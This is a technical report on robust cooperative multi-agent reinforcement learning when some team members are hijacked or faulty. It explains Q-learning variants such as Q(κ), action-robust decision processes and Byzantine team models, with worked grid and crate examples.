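# Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning when cooperating agents may be compromised or malfunction

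## Cooperative learning and the ways a team can lose control of a member

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and receive one common reward, as when robots carry a load together or controllers at different junctions try to keep a city's traffic moving. Most of the successful methods assume that every agent reliably executes the action its learned policy prescribes, an assumption that *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly.

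Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning, in the sense used in this report, deals with teams in which some agents may be compromised or malfunctioning. An agent is compromised if an attacker has taken it over, and malfunctioning if a fault is producing its actions with no goal behind them. Researchers also borrow the term "Byzantine" from distributed computing for an agent that may do anything, through malice or fault, while still appearing to work. In each case, the aim is to find a policy for the remaining agents that lets the team still perform acceptably.

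### One walker, two controllers

In *Learning robust policies when losing control*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues use an example in which a walker must get from the top left corner of a ten-by-ten grid to the bottom right. At each step, a horizontal controller either moves the walker one cell right or does nothing, and a vertical controller either moves it one cell down or does nothing. They choose at the same time, so the walker can also move diagonally or stay where it is. The team loses 1 point for each step, or 1,000 for a step into a puddle, which also ends the run.

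Suppose for now that a single controller picks among the four moves. The problem is then a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. As Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it, it has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (the moves), a transition function T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the walker got there. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run (an episode), usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

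r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy π afterwards. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

where the outer sum runs over next states s′ and the inner one over next actions a′. For the best possible policy, a maximum over a′ takes the place of the inner sum. An agent that does not know T or R can still learn this optimal Q-function from experience. After each step it moves its old estimate a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards what it has just seen:

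Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This method is called Q-learning. For example, if the estimate for "down" in some cell is −8, the step gives a reward of −1 and the best move in the new cell has an estimate of −5, then the target with γ = 1 is −6. A learning rate of α = 0.5 moves the estimate to −7. The estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

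Because that formula takes a maximum, it values a cell by its best move alone, so a cell on the edge of a puddle has the same value as any other cell with an equally short path to the goal. On the puddle grid, ordinary Q-learning therefore finds the shortest path, which runs close to the water. That path is fine for a walker that always makes the chosen move.

When the walker's control is split between two controllers again, the problem becomes a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to n agents. Each agent i has its own set of actions, and all agents act at once, forming a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Transitions and rewards depend on this joint action. In general, each agent has its own reward function, but in a cooperative team every member receives the same shared reward. The Q-function takes the state and the whole joint action as arguments,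 so for the walker it is Q(s, a₁, a₂). The number of joint actions is the product of the numbers of actions available to each agent, which is four for the two controllers but nearly ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

### What each agent sees

If every agent sees the full state, the split makes little difference in principle. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that one can solve the team's problem as a single Markov decision process over joint actions and then give each agent its part of the joint policy.

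Agents in real teams rarely observe the full state. Under partial observation, each agent receives only a local observation, such as the view from a robot's own camera. Because one observation may fit many states, the agent bases its choice on its whole history of observations and actions. This makes good joint policies much harder to find. Computing an optimal policy takes polynomial time for a finite Markov decision process, but for a team with separate local views it takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

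The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state and all agents' actions and policies. After deployment, each agent acts on its own observations. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the approach formally, but it takes two main forms. Some methods learn a joint Q-function built from one small Q-function per agent, and each agent keeps its own. Others train a critic, a network that estimates the value of the full state and joint action, and use it to improve a separate policy for each agent. The agents do not use the critic after deployment.

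Mguni and colleagues argue that this scheme makes teams fragile. During training, each agent forms expectations about partners whose actions it may be unable to see later, and coordination depends on those expectations. When a partner stops behaving as it did in training, the agent keeps acting as if the partner were still doing its part. The same holds when the team is a single machine, such as a simulated body or a robotic hand, with a separate agent for each part.

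### The planned action and the executed action

A model of lost control needs two joint actions where the stochastic game has one. The planned action a is what the team's policy chose. The executed action ā is what actually happened after any attack or fault. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, write this compactly: if B is the set of compromised agents and u the list of actions that the attacker substitutes for theirs, then

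ā = (a₋B, u)

where a₋B stands for the planned actions of everyone outside B. Rewards and transitions follow ā. The team chooses one thing and lives with the consequences of another.

On the puddle grid, if the plan is "down" and an attacker has taken over the horizontal controller, the walker moves diagonally, perhaps into the puddle it was meant to avoid. If the attacker has taken over the vertical controller, the walker stays where it is and the team loses one point. In both cases the team still chooses half of the joint action, so it loses only part of its control.

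*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extends the distinction between planned and executed joint actions to the Q-function, defining one for each. The value of a planned action is the average value of the executed actions it may turn into, weighted by their probabilities. A team needs this value to choose its actions. An ordinary learner whose training never includes a failure does not need to distinguish the two Q-functions.

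A one-step game shows how far they can diverge. Robots A and B have to move a crate, and A stands at the heavy end. Each robot can lift, push or wait, and the table gives the shared reward for each executed joint action.

| | B lifts | B pushes | B waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A lifts** | 12 | −9 | −18 |
| **A pushes** | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| **A waits** | −6 | 3 | 0 |

A reliable team should lift together and collect 12. If the team loses control of B's action, it can choose only the row, which is A's action. If A lifts, the worst B can do is wait, and the heavy end tips over for −18. The worst case is −6 if A waits and 0 if A pushes. If B instead acts at random, with each action equally likely, the team averages −5 when A lifts, −1 when A waits and 3 when A pushes. In both cases, lifting is A's worst choice, although it is A's part in the best plan for a reliable team.

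A cautious plan can, however, earn less when nothing goes wrong. The nominal return is what the team earns when no agent fails, and the attacked return is what it earns when one does. "Both push" has a nominal return of 6 and a worst attacked return of 0 if B fails, while "both lift" has 12 and −18. Let κ (kappa) be the assumed probability, per step, that the team loses control of an agent. In this example, the agent is B and a worst-case attacker takes control of it. The two plans have the same average return at κ = 1/4, and lifting earns more on average when κ is lower. The κ-operator, one of the earlier learning rules for this problem, uses κ to weight the two outcomes inside the Q-learning update.

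### Questions that separate the models

The best plan in the crate game depends on which robot can fail. If only A is unreliable, B should lift, because the worst case is −6, compared with −9 for pushing and −18 for waiting. If either robot may fail, but not both, no fixed plan guarantees more than −6. The most attractive plan that guarantees −6 is "A pushes, B lifts", which earns nothing when both robots work. Models therefore allow failures in one known agent, any single agent, or any group of up to k out of n. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) let an attack hit at most one of two agents in a step, each with probability κ/2. Sun and Wang allow for an unknown group of unreliable agents.

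A team can lose control of a member for a single step, as when something knocks a robot's arm, for several steps, for a whole episode, or permanently. In the model of Klima and colleagues, a random draw at each step determines who is in control. Li, Guo and colleagues choose the compromised agent at the start of an episode and keep it compromised until the end. Sun and Wang keep the same group compromised in every episode. Longer losses do more harm, but they also give more evidence to teammates, who can adapt to a partner that has misbehaved for fifty steps in ways they cannot adapt to one bad step. When control returns, the team has to continue from whatever state the loss left it in. A policy can cope well during a disturbance but recover badly from it, or the reverse.

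Failures also differ in what the failed agent does. A broken actuator may produce random actions or freeze on one. Even faults without an aim vary in their effects. In the crate game, a frozen robot B is harmless if it freezes while lifting and ruinous if it freezes while waiting. An attacker does have an aim, and the usual benchmark is the worst-case response, which is the behaviour that lowers the team's return most against the team's actual policy. Such a response always exists in the setting of Li, Guo and colleagues because the team's policies, once fixed, are part of the attacker's environment. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward reversed. It is less clear whether a team should prepare for that attacker. Most real faults have no aim, and Mguni and colleagues warn that training against an opponent that tries to do maximum harm often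 produces overly timid agents.

An attacker's power also depends on what it sees. Sun and Wang distinguish an insider, which sees the team's planned joint action before substituting its own part, from a blind attacker, which must act without seeing it. Suppose two robots earn a reward only if they go through the same one of two doors, and an attacker controls one of them. Against a blind attacker, the other robot can choose a door by tossing a coin and will succeed half the time. An insider sees which door the coin selected and always takes the other. Randomising may therefore be essential to the team's best policy against a blind attacker, but it gains the team nothing against an insider.

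Failures also differ in how easily teammates can notice them. If a robot visibly stops, the others can switch to a plan for a smaller team. Byzantine failures are harder to notice because the agent keeps acting and looks functional. In Sun and Wang's model, the team sees its own plan, the states and the rewards, but never the executed action or which agent is faulty. Li, Guo and colleagues also hide which agent is faulty, though their agents can gather clues from what they observe. Where agents only exchange messages, they can discard a suspicious message before it does harm, but a physical action, such as moving a crate, has already taken effect by the time teammates can detect it.

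### Noisy sensors and wrong models

Lost control is one of several failures that can occur after deployment, and they are easy to confuse. Under observation noise, the agent still chooses its own actions but chooses badly because its observations are wrong. If a sensor places the walker one cell too far left, the controllers pick a move that suits the neighbouring cell. Better sensors or a memory of earlier readings would help in that case, but not when somebody else is operating a controller, so the remedy has to come from that controller's partners.

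Disturbed actions are closer to loss of control, but still differ from it. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) studies an adversary that adds a perturbation δ to the chosen action, with no component of δ larger than a limit ε. When ε is small, the executed action stays near the planned one, whereas an agent the team no longer controls may do the exact opposite of what was planned.

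Losing control of an agent's actions can be treated as a special case of having an inaccurate model of the environment. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition and reward laws may be any member of a given set, and the policy has to do well under the worst of them. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study a single agent whose chosen action is replaced, with a fixed probability, by one an adversary picks. They prove that this is a robust Markov decision process in which each law in the set is a mixture of what happens under the agent's own action and what happens under some policy of the adversary.

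So action loss is a highly structured form of model error. In the general problem, someone has to decide how wrong the model might be, often without a clear basis. With lost actions, the set of possible models follows from the actions the failed agent could take and the probability of losing control of that agent. This also limits the possible damage, and a plan can rely on that limit. For example, a hijacked horizontal controller can push the walker into a puddle, but it cannot move the walker upwards or make the puddle deeper.

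Experiments indicate that the differences matter in practice. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao et al., 2025) reports over 82,620 experiments on robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic lights and power-grid voltage, which disturbed observations, actions and the environment separately. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to another. For example, policies that withstood disturbed actions across the whole team could fail when a single agent received noisy observations. The action disturbances were fairly mild (a 10% share of a random or hostile policy for every agent, or 20% for one), so the study provides little evidence about an agent that is lost completely. It does suggest that a good score with noisy sensors is weak evidence of how a team will cope with a lost member.

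## Learning a safe policy when the chance of losing control is known

In the simplest case, the designer knows how often the team will lose control of an agent and what kind of controller will take over. A small change to the Q-learning update then yields a more cautious policy. Klima and colleagues proposed this change in 2018 and tested it on the puddle grid. In 2019, they generalized it, proved that the estimates converge, and ran further tests. The two versions treat the healthy members of a team differently, which can change the value of a state considerably.

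### An average over possible controllers

The 2018 paper describes loss of control with a control transition function, C. The ordinary transition function T gives the next state, and C gives the next controller, drawn from a list. For a single agent, the list may contain just the agent's own policy and one outside policy. For a team, it can also include partial control, such as agent 1 following its policy while an attacker moves agent 2. In its general form, C may depend on the state, the last action and who was in control one step earlier.

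The learning rules use a simpler version in which a fresh random draw at each step decides who is in control. Let p(σ | s) be the probability that controller σ acts in state s, and σ(a | s) the probability that this controller then executes action a. The value of the state is an average over controllers and over what each of them would do:

V(s) = Σ p(σ | s) Σ σ(a | s) Q(s, a)

The Q-learning update keeps its form, with this average in place of the maximum:

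Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Klima and colleagues call the replacement the κ-operator. Different lists of controllers give different algorithms. In Q(κ), the agent takes its best action when it is in control, and an attacker takes the worst action otherwise:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

If the danger is a random fault, the plain average of Q(s, a) over all actions replaces the minimum.

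Expected SARSA(κ) changes the other term. Q-learning evaluates a policy that always picks the best action, whereas the SARSA family of methods evaluates the policy that the agent actually follows during training, exploration included. The agents in these experiments explore with an ε-greedy policy π, which picks an action at random with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. The value of a state is then

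V(s) = (1 − κ) Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + κ min Q(s, a)

A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a walker can enter either a cell on the edge of a cliff or a cell one row back. Each cell offers four moves, and κ and ε are both 0.1.

| | Edge cell | One row back |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimates for the four moves** | −4, −5, −6, −110 | −5, −6, −6, −7 |
| **Value in Q-learning** | −4 | −5 |
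| **Value in Q(κ), random fault** | −6.7 | −5.1 |
| **Value in Q(κ), attacker** | −14.6 | −5.2 |
| **Value in Expected SARSA(κ), attacker** | −17.1 | −5.3 |

Ordinary Q-learning ranks the edge cell higher, and all the other rules rank it lower. With these estimates held fixed, the ranking reverses once κ exceeds about 1% for an attacker and about 4% for a random fault.

Ordinary Expected SARSA with ε = 0.1 computes exactly the random-fault value for κ = 0.1, because both mix 90% of the best action with 10% of a random one. By accounting for its own random exploration, Expected SARSA therefore also accounts for random faults, even if it wasn't designed to. This makes it a stronger baseline than plain Q-learning in the tests below.

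### Training without attacks

The learner can make all of these updates without ever being attacked, because Q(s, a) is the value of executing action a in state s, and the consequences are the same whoever chose the action. A walker that has stepped in a puddle while exploring can estimate how bad it would be if an attacker sent it there. The learner can therefore find the attacker's move by taking a minimum over its own table of estimates. It could still learn from real attacks how often they happen and what the attacker wants, but here the designer supplies both.

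Klima and colleagues mention the alternative of adding a marker to the state that records who is in control and letting the agent learn about attacks from experience. This doubles the number of states, and the agent can only learn from attacks that happen during training. At a rate of one attack per thousand steps, it would need a very long training run to meet several in every state. Including κ in the update lets the agent prepare for events it has never seen. The designer can also use κ to set how cautious the agent is, rather than to estimate the chance of losing control. The 2018 paper describes the control transition function as a robustness target that the designer chooses.

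The method requires the learner to try the harmful actions often enough to learn how much harm they do, which is safe in a grid world but may damage a real machine. It also assumes that the outside controller can use only actions already available to the agent, and that the controller's behaviour follows from the team's own Q-function, as it does for an attacker that minimises the team's return.

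For an attacker with some other goal, Klima and colleagues propose learning a second Q-function from the same experience. The learner scales each update by μ(a | s)/π(a | s), where μ is the attacker's policy, so that actions the attacker would favour count for more. They did not test this case. Their algorithms also use the same κ in every state, although real attackers may wait for a critical moment. Mguni and colleagues address this problem by learning when faults should occur.

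### When only half of the plan survives

A single agent's planned action has no effect while somebody else is in control. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest Q-value and ignore the risk of losing control in the present step. The Q-values already include the risk of losing it later. This reasoning fails for a team. If an attacker takes control of agent 1, agent 2 still carries out its half of the plan, which may produce a bad result when combined with the attacker's action.

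In both papers, an attacker takes control of at most one of two agents in a step, each with probability κ/2, but the formulas for the value of the next state differ. Neither paper compares the formulas, so the following example and its numbers are this report's own. The table gives the Q-values of the executed joint actions in some state, and κ is 0.2.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
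| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 10 | 8 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | −30 | 6 |

The 2018 rule starts from the greedy plan, the joint action with the highest Q-value, which is (0, 0). It keeps that plan fixed and lets the attacker change one half of it. An attacker on agent 1 turns 10 into −30, and an attacker on agent 2 turns 10 into 8. The value of the state is

0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) + 0.1 × 8 = 5.8

The 2019 rule, as printed, is

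V(s) = (1 − κ) max max Q + (κ/2) min max Q + (κ/2) min max Q

where the middle term minimises over agent 1's actions and maximises over agent 2's, and the last term does the reverse. If the attacker makes agent 1 play 1, agent 2 now answers with 1, and the outcome is 6 instead of −30. The worst outcome of an attack on agent 2 is still 8. The value comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.4.

According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, "min max" means that an all-knowing attacker moves last. In the printed formula, though, the attacker commits to an action first and the healthy agent replies. Swapping the two operations still gives a value of 9.4 in this example, so it does not close the gap of 3.6. The gap arises because the 2019 rule lets the healthy agent change its plan when its partner comes under attack. Even with the attacker moving last, agent 2 would have to play 0 in normal steps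 and 1 whenever agent 1 is compromised, which requires knowing about the attack before acting.

If the agents cannot know this in time, they have to commit to one plan for all cases. The best they can do is to choose the joint action (a₁, a₂) that maximises

(1 − κ) Q(a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min Q(b, a₂) + (κ/2) min Q(a₁, b)

where each minimum runs over the attacker's action b. Here that means playing (0, 1), with a value of 6.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 7.8. The plan gives up 2 points when nothing goes wrong and avoids the −30.

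| How the healthy agent behaves | Value for any κ | Value at κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to the greedy plan (2018)** | 10 − 21κ | 5.8 |
| **Reacts to the attack (2019)** | 10 − 3κ | 9.4 |
| **Keeps to a plan chosen with the attack in mind** | the larger of 10 − 21κ and 8 − κ | 7.8 |

The best committed plan changes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) at κ = 0.1, where both are worth 7.9.

The 2018 value is accurate for a plan that is not the best one. The 2019 value is accurate only for teams that can detect an attack and respond within the same step. If a team learns with the 2019 rule but then plays the greedy joint action, it will earn 5.8 in this state, while the values of earlier states are computed as if it earned 9.4. Both rules can still lead a team to avoid dangerous states, because the losses lower the value of entering them, but a team that acts greedily does not take the safer plan once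 it is in one.

The result above also depends on splitting the chance of losing control equally between the two agents. *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) instead lets the attacker choose its victims, because some members of a network are more vulnerable or more vital than others. Its algorithm, RoM-Q, considers every possible group of victims of a given size, solves a small optimisation problem for each, and backs up the value for the worst group. It too needs no simulated attacks during training. In the example above, an attacker that can choose will always take agent 1, so the committed team should switch to (0, 1) at a κ of about 0.05 instead of 0.1.

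### Why the estimates converge

Because each estimate depends on other estimates, the updates could drift or oscillate forever. The 2019 proof that they converge relies on non-expansions. An operation on a table of Q-values is a non-expansion if, whenever two tables differ by at most d in every entry, the results also differ by at most d.

Taking a maximum is a non-expansion, because if no entry of a table changes by more than 1, the largest entry can't change by more than 1 either. The same is true of taking a minimum, of a weighted average whose weights are positive and sum to one, and of applying these operations one after another. The value in Q(κ) is a weighted average of a maximum and a minimum, and the 2019 two-agent value is a weighted average of max–max and min–max terms, so both are non-expansions.

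Discounting shrinks the difference between any two Q-tables. The target is r + γV(s′), and the reward is the same for both tables, so if they differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one sweep through all states and actions. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 10 shrinks to at most 9, then 8.1, and falls below 0.1 after 44 sweeps. All starting tables therefore approach the same final table, the robust Q-function for that κ. A learner that updates from one noisy step at a time also converges to this table with probability one if rewards are bounded and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold.

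Klima and colleagues prove this for Expected SARSA(κ) with a fixed exploration rate, but leave open whether it also holds when exploration fades out. They also show that if κ shrinks to zero, the estimates approach the ordinary optimal Q-function. For this second result, Expected SARSA(κ) again needs an extra condition, which is that exploration never stops but the policy becomes greedy in the limit.

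The argument does not cover the 2018 rule for teams, because choosing the greedy plan first and then letting the attacker respond is not a non-expansion. In the example above, if the estimate for (0, 1) rises from just under 10 to just over 10, the greedy plan switches from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the value of the state jumps by 3.6, from about 6.0 to about 9.6. The 2018 rule may still converge, but showing that would require a different proof. The rule that picks the best committed plan has no such jump, since it takes a maximum over weighted averages, and the proof applies to it directly.

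The proof also does not cover the 2019 experiments, which use γ = 1. It needs γ to be less than 1, because with γ = 1 the differences between tables may not shrink. Undiscounted problems often still have a unique solution if every sensible policy eventually ends the episode. That seems likely on these grids, where a walker in control for enough steps in a row will reach the goal, but the paper does not make this argument.

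*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the difficulty for tasks of fixed length. It studies a single agent that loses control with a fixed probability at each of H steps. The remaining value after step H is zero, so one can compute the values backward from step H to the first step. The formula at each step is the same mixture of maximum and minimum as in Q(κ), and it needs no discounting.

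### When the loss lasts for a spell

So far, each step has had its own independent draw. A jammed motor or an intruder is more likely to stay for a while. Suppose that a controller in good order fails with probability 0.01 per step, and that a failed one recovers with probability 0.09 per step. In the long run, the share of lost steps is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1

which is the same as for independent draws with κ = 0.1. The pattern is very different, though. The average spell lasts 1/0.09, or about 11 steps, and the average stretch of normal control lasts 100.

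| | Independent draws | Spells |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of steps lost** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Probability that two given successive steps are both lost** | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| **Probability that three given successive steps are all lost** | 0.001 | 0.083 |
| **Probability of ten clean steps after a normal one** | 0.35 | 0.90 |

A single value of κ, the chance of losing control, does not specify whether control is lost independently at each step or in spells of several steps. If a walker keeps three cells away from a cliff, an attacker needs three steps in a row to push it over. This margin works well when losses are independent and badly when they come in spells, though most short crossings meet no spell at all.

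With spells, the value of a state depends on who was in control a moment ago, so the controller's identity has to become part of the state. In the single-agent case, the learner can keep two Q-functions, one for actions executed while the agent is in control and one for actions executed while the attacker is. Each has its own value for the next state:

V_agent(s) = 0.99 max Q_agent(s, a) + 0.01 min Q_attacker(s, a)

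V_attacker(s) = 0.09 max Q_agent(s, a) + 0.91 min Q_attacker(s, a)

With independent draws, the weights in the two lines would be equal and one Q-function would be enough. One is also enough if the risk depends on the place but not on the previous controller, since the state already includes the place. If the chance of recovery depends on how long the spell has lasted, the learner must also track its duration. Training still requires no attacks, because the reward and next state do not depend on who chose the action, so the learner can update both Q-functions from each ordinary step.

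A single agent does not need to know whether it is in control, because its choices take effect only when it is. In a team, the healthy agents keep acting while a partner is out of control. If they can see which partner has failed, they can follow a separate plan for each case, which helps more the longer the failure lasts. Otherwise, they have to infer the failure from what happens, so they can only estimate the marker in the state that records it.

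The 2018 paper's definition of the control transition function allows for spells, but its algorithms and tests do not include them. Klima and colleagues suggest borrowing from the options framework, in which an option is a policy that runs from a permitted starting state until a stopping condition holds. A spell would then be a "malicious" option that the team cannot decline.

### Tests on puddles and cliffs

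In the 2018 puddle grid, an attack on one controller reverses that controller's half of the move. Q(κ) learned longer paths as κ increased.

| κ | Length of the learned path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 16 |

The penalty is 1,000 for a puddle and 1 for each step, so three extra steps are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of ending in a puddle by about 0.3 percentage points. The walker can never move left or up, so it can't enter puddles to its left or above it. Even at high κ, the paths therefore pass close to the right-hand side of puddles while avoiding the left.

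In the main comparison, Klima and colleagues trained each method for 50,000 episodes, tested it for another 50,000 under attack, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Attack rates ran from 0.001 to 0.9 per step, and κ matched the true rate. Q(κ) had the best average return across this range, and Expected SARSA(κ) also beat Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. At an attack rate of 0.001, Q(κ) stepped into puddles more often than some of the baselines but had a better return, because the steps it saved outweighed the occasional accident. This is as expected for a rule based on averages. A designer who wants to avoid accidents regardless of the effect on return would set κ higher.

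They also tested wrong values of κ, since a designer will rarely know it exactly. With κ fixed at 0.01, Q(κ) remained the best method for true attack rates of up to 0.05. With κ fixed at 0.1, it was the best at true rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Underestimating the attack rate by a factor of two to five was thus tolerable on this grid. When κ was 0.1 and attacks were rarer than that, Q(κ) was no longer the best, presumably because the long detour was seldom useful. Q(κ), like Q-learning, also needed more episodes to learn a good path than the SARSA variants did.

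The 2019 tests used two grids on which a fall loses 100 points and sends the walker back to the start. On one, a single agent walks along a cliff. On the other, two agents steer a robot past puddles. One can stay, move up or move down, and the other can stay, move left, or move right by one or two cells. Klima and colleagues first let attacks or random errors occur in 10% of steps during learning. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ methods did better than the baselines, especially under attack. After 100,000 episodes, the κ methods beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

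They then trained without any disturbance and added attacks only in testing, at rates from 0.001 to 0.2. This tests more directly the claim that a team can prepare for an attack without having seen one. On the puddle grid, Q(κ) performed best at every rate. Even at 0.001, it found a path no longer than Q-learning's but further from the water. On the cliff grid, the κ methods did about as well as SARSA and Expected SARSA in parts of the range. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe paths there. Exploration probably contributes too, because it resembles random faults and so already pushes Expected SARSA away from the edge. When κ was held at 0.1 and the true rate varied around it, the κ methods beat every baseline on the puddle grid and roughly matched SARSA on the cliff grid.

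The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from small grids where a table can hold every Q-value. The tested attacks also matched the update's assumptions. They occurred independently at each step, hit at most one controller and minimised the Q-value. The experiments with a wrong κ varied how often attacks occurred, but not what the attacker did or how long it kept control.

### Action-robust decision processes

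Tessler and colleagues arrived at nearly the same problem in 2019 from the side of robot control. They define two action-robust decision processes for a single agent, both with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that is not a learning rate. The probabilistic version is the random takeover of the single-agent Q(κ), with α in the role of κ. In the noisy version, the adversary never takes over completely but always pulls the action towards its own choice, so that the executed action is

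ā = (1 − α) a + α b

where a is the planned action and b the adversary's. A sudden push resembles the probabilistic version, and a robot that is heavier than expected resembles the noisy one.

In the probabilistic version, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because either the agent or the adversary is in control at each step and their choices never interact within it. In the noisy version their choices do interact, and the agent can do better by randomising. Suppose an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1, α is one half, and the reward is the distance of the executed number from zero. If the agent always picks the same number, the adversary can cancel it by picking the opposite. If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1, and the adversary cannot see the result, the average reward is one half whatever the adversary does.

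A team that loses one member is closer to the noisy version in this respect, because the healthy agents and the attacker act in the same step. Treating the whole team as a single agent is therefore risky. In the two-agent example with κ = 0.2, the single-agent formula gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. This is far more pessimistic than any of the team rules, because the formula assumes the attacker controls both agents at once. But the fragile plan (0, 0) still ranks highest, because the choice of plan has no effect once the attacker controls the whole team.

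For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues prove that a two-step loop converges. In each round, the agent computes its best policy against the current adversary, then the adversary makes a one-step improvement against the agent. Each round shrinks the remaining error by the factor γ. The guarantee requires solving a full decision problem exactly in every round. It also depends on the set of models behind the process being rectangular, meaning that the worst case can differ freely from state to state.

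Liu and colleagues instead ask how much experience an agent needs when it does not know the environment. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm comes within a small margin d of the best worst-case return after roughly SAH³/d² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of this many episodes, whatever the method, so by this measure preparing for takeovers requires little extra data. But for a team, A is the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the bound becomes useless for large teams.

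Unlike Q(κ), this algorithm executes adversarial actions while training in a simulator, with the assumed takeover probability. It learned in fewer episodes than the method of Klima and colleagues on the cliff grid and on a simulated pendulum. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the adversarial actions, because the new algorithm also builds a model of the environment and explores more systematically.

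Tessler and colleagues addressed that question more directly. They trained neural networks to control simulated robots, with one network for the agent and another for the adversary. With α at 0.1, both versions beat the ordinary method in most tasks, including when nothing disturbed the robot. On the pendulum, the probabilistic version did worse, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task. They then kept the robust update but let the agent alone choose the actions during training, which is close to what Klima and colleagues recommend. The noisy version kept most of its gains, but the probabilistic version gained nothing without the adversary's actions in the training data.

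This is consistent with the result for tables. On a small grid, exploration eventually tries every action everywhere, so the agent estimates the value of a disastrous action from experience. A neural network has to extrapolate to states and actions that the agent seldom visits, and the minimum in Q(κ) depends on those estimates. It seems safest to conclude that a team can do without simulated attacks when its own exploration covers what an attacker might do, and that this condition is hard to meet outside small problems.

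## A hidden group of compromised agents that overwrites the team's plan

The κ-operator works only if the designer specifies the probability of losing control and knows what kind of controller takes over. Sun and Wang study a team that knows neither. Some members are compromised from the start, nobody knows which, and the team has to learn a safe policy while those members interfere.

In this model, called the Byzantine team Markov decision process, a central controller sees the state and announces a joint action a. The compromised group B sees a and replaces its own part with u. The executed action (a₋B, u), where a₋B is the other agents' part of a, yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a new state. Each episode has H steps, and the team plays K episodes from the same starting state. B and the environment stay the same throughout. The controller never observes u or B.

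The attacker may overwrite actions at every step, at random or by a rule that depends on everything that has happened so far. This model therefore has no quota κ. The aim is to find what performance the team can guarantee even if the compromised agents do as much damage as they can at every step.

The security value W(π) of a policy π is the lowest expected return that any attacker behaviour can cause, and v* is the highest security value of any policy. The value of v* depends on which agents are compromised. In the crate game, v* is 0 if robot B is compromised and −6 if robot A is, whereas a planner who has to guard against either robot can guarantee only −6. This makes v* a demanding benchmark, because the team has to learn to do as well as one that knew from the start which robot to distrust.

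### From overwritten actions to a robust decision process

Suppose the team plans action a in state s. Each overwrite u then gives a probability distribution over the reward and next state. An attacker that randomises among overwrites produces a weighted average of these distributions, and it can produce any weighted average by choosing the probabilities. The distributions the team may face are therefore exactly these averages.

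The attacker sees the plan before it acts, and it has no quota to save up. Its choice after one plan in one state therefore doesn't restrict its choice after another plan or in another state. The literature calls a set of models with this property (s, a)-rectangular. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) describes it as an adversary that selects the worst transition probabilities independently for each state and action. The team's problem is then a robust Markov decision process, and one can solve it backwards from the last step:

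V_h(s) = max min E[ R + V_{h+1}(S′) ]

Here V_h(s) is the return that the team can guarantee from state s at step h. The maximum is over planned actions a, and the minimum is over overwrites u. R and S′ are the reward and next state after (a₋B, u), and the value after step H is zero.

The minimum needs to cover only single overwrites, not random mixtures of them, because an average of several outcomes is never lower than the lowest of them. If the team's policy depends only on the state and the step, the attacker gains nothing from memory, because the worst continuation from a given state and step is the same whatever came before. Randomising doesn't help the team either, because a random plan guarantees only an average of what the individual plans guarantee. A deterministic policy, with one joint action for each state and step, therefore attains v*.

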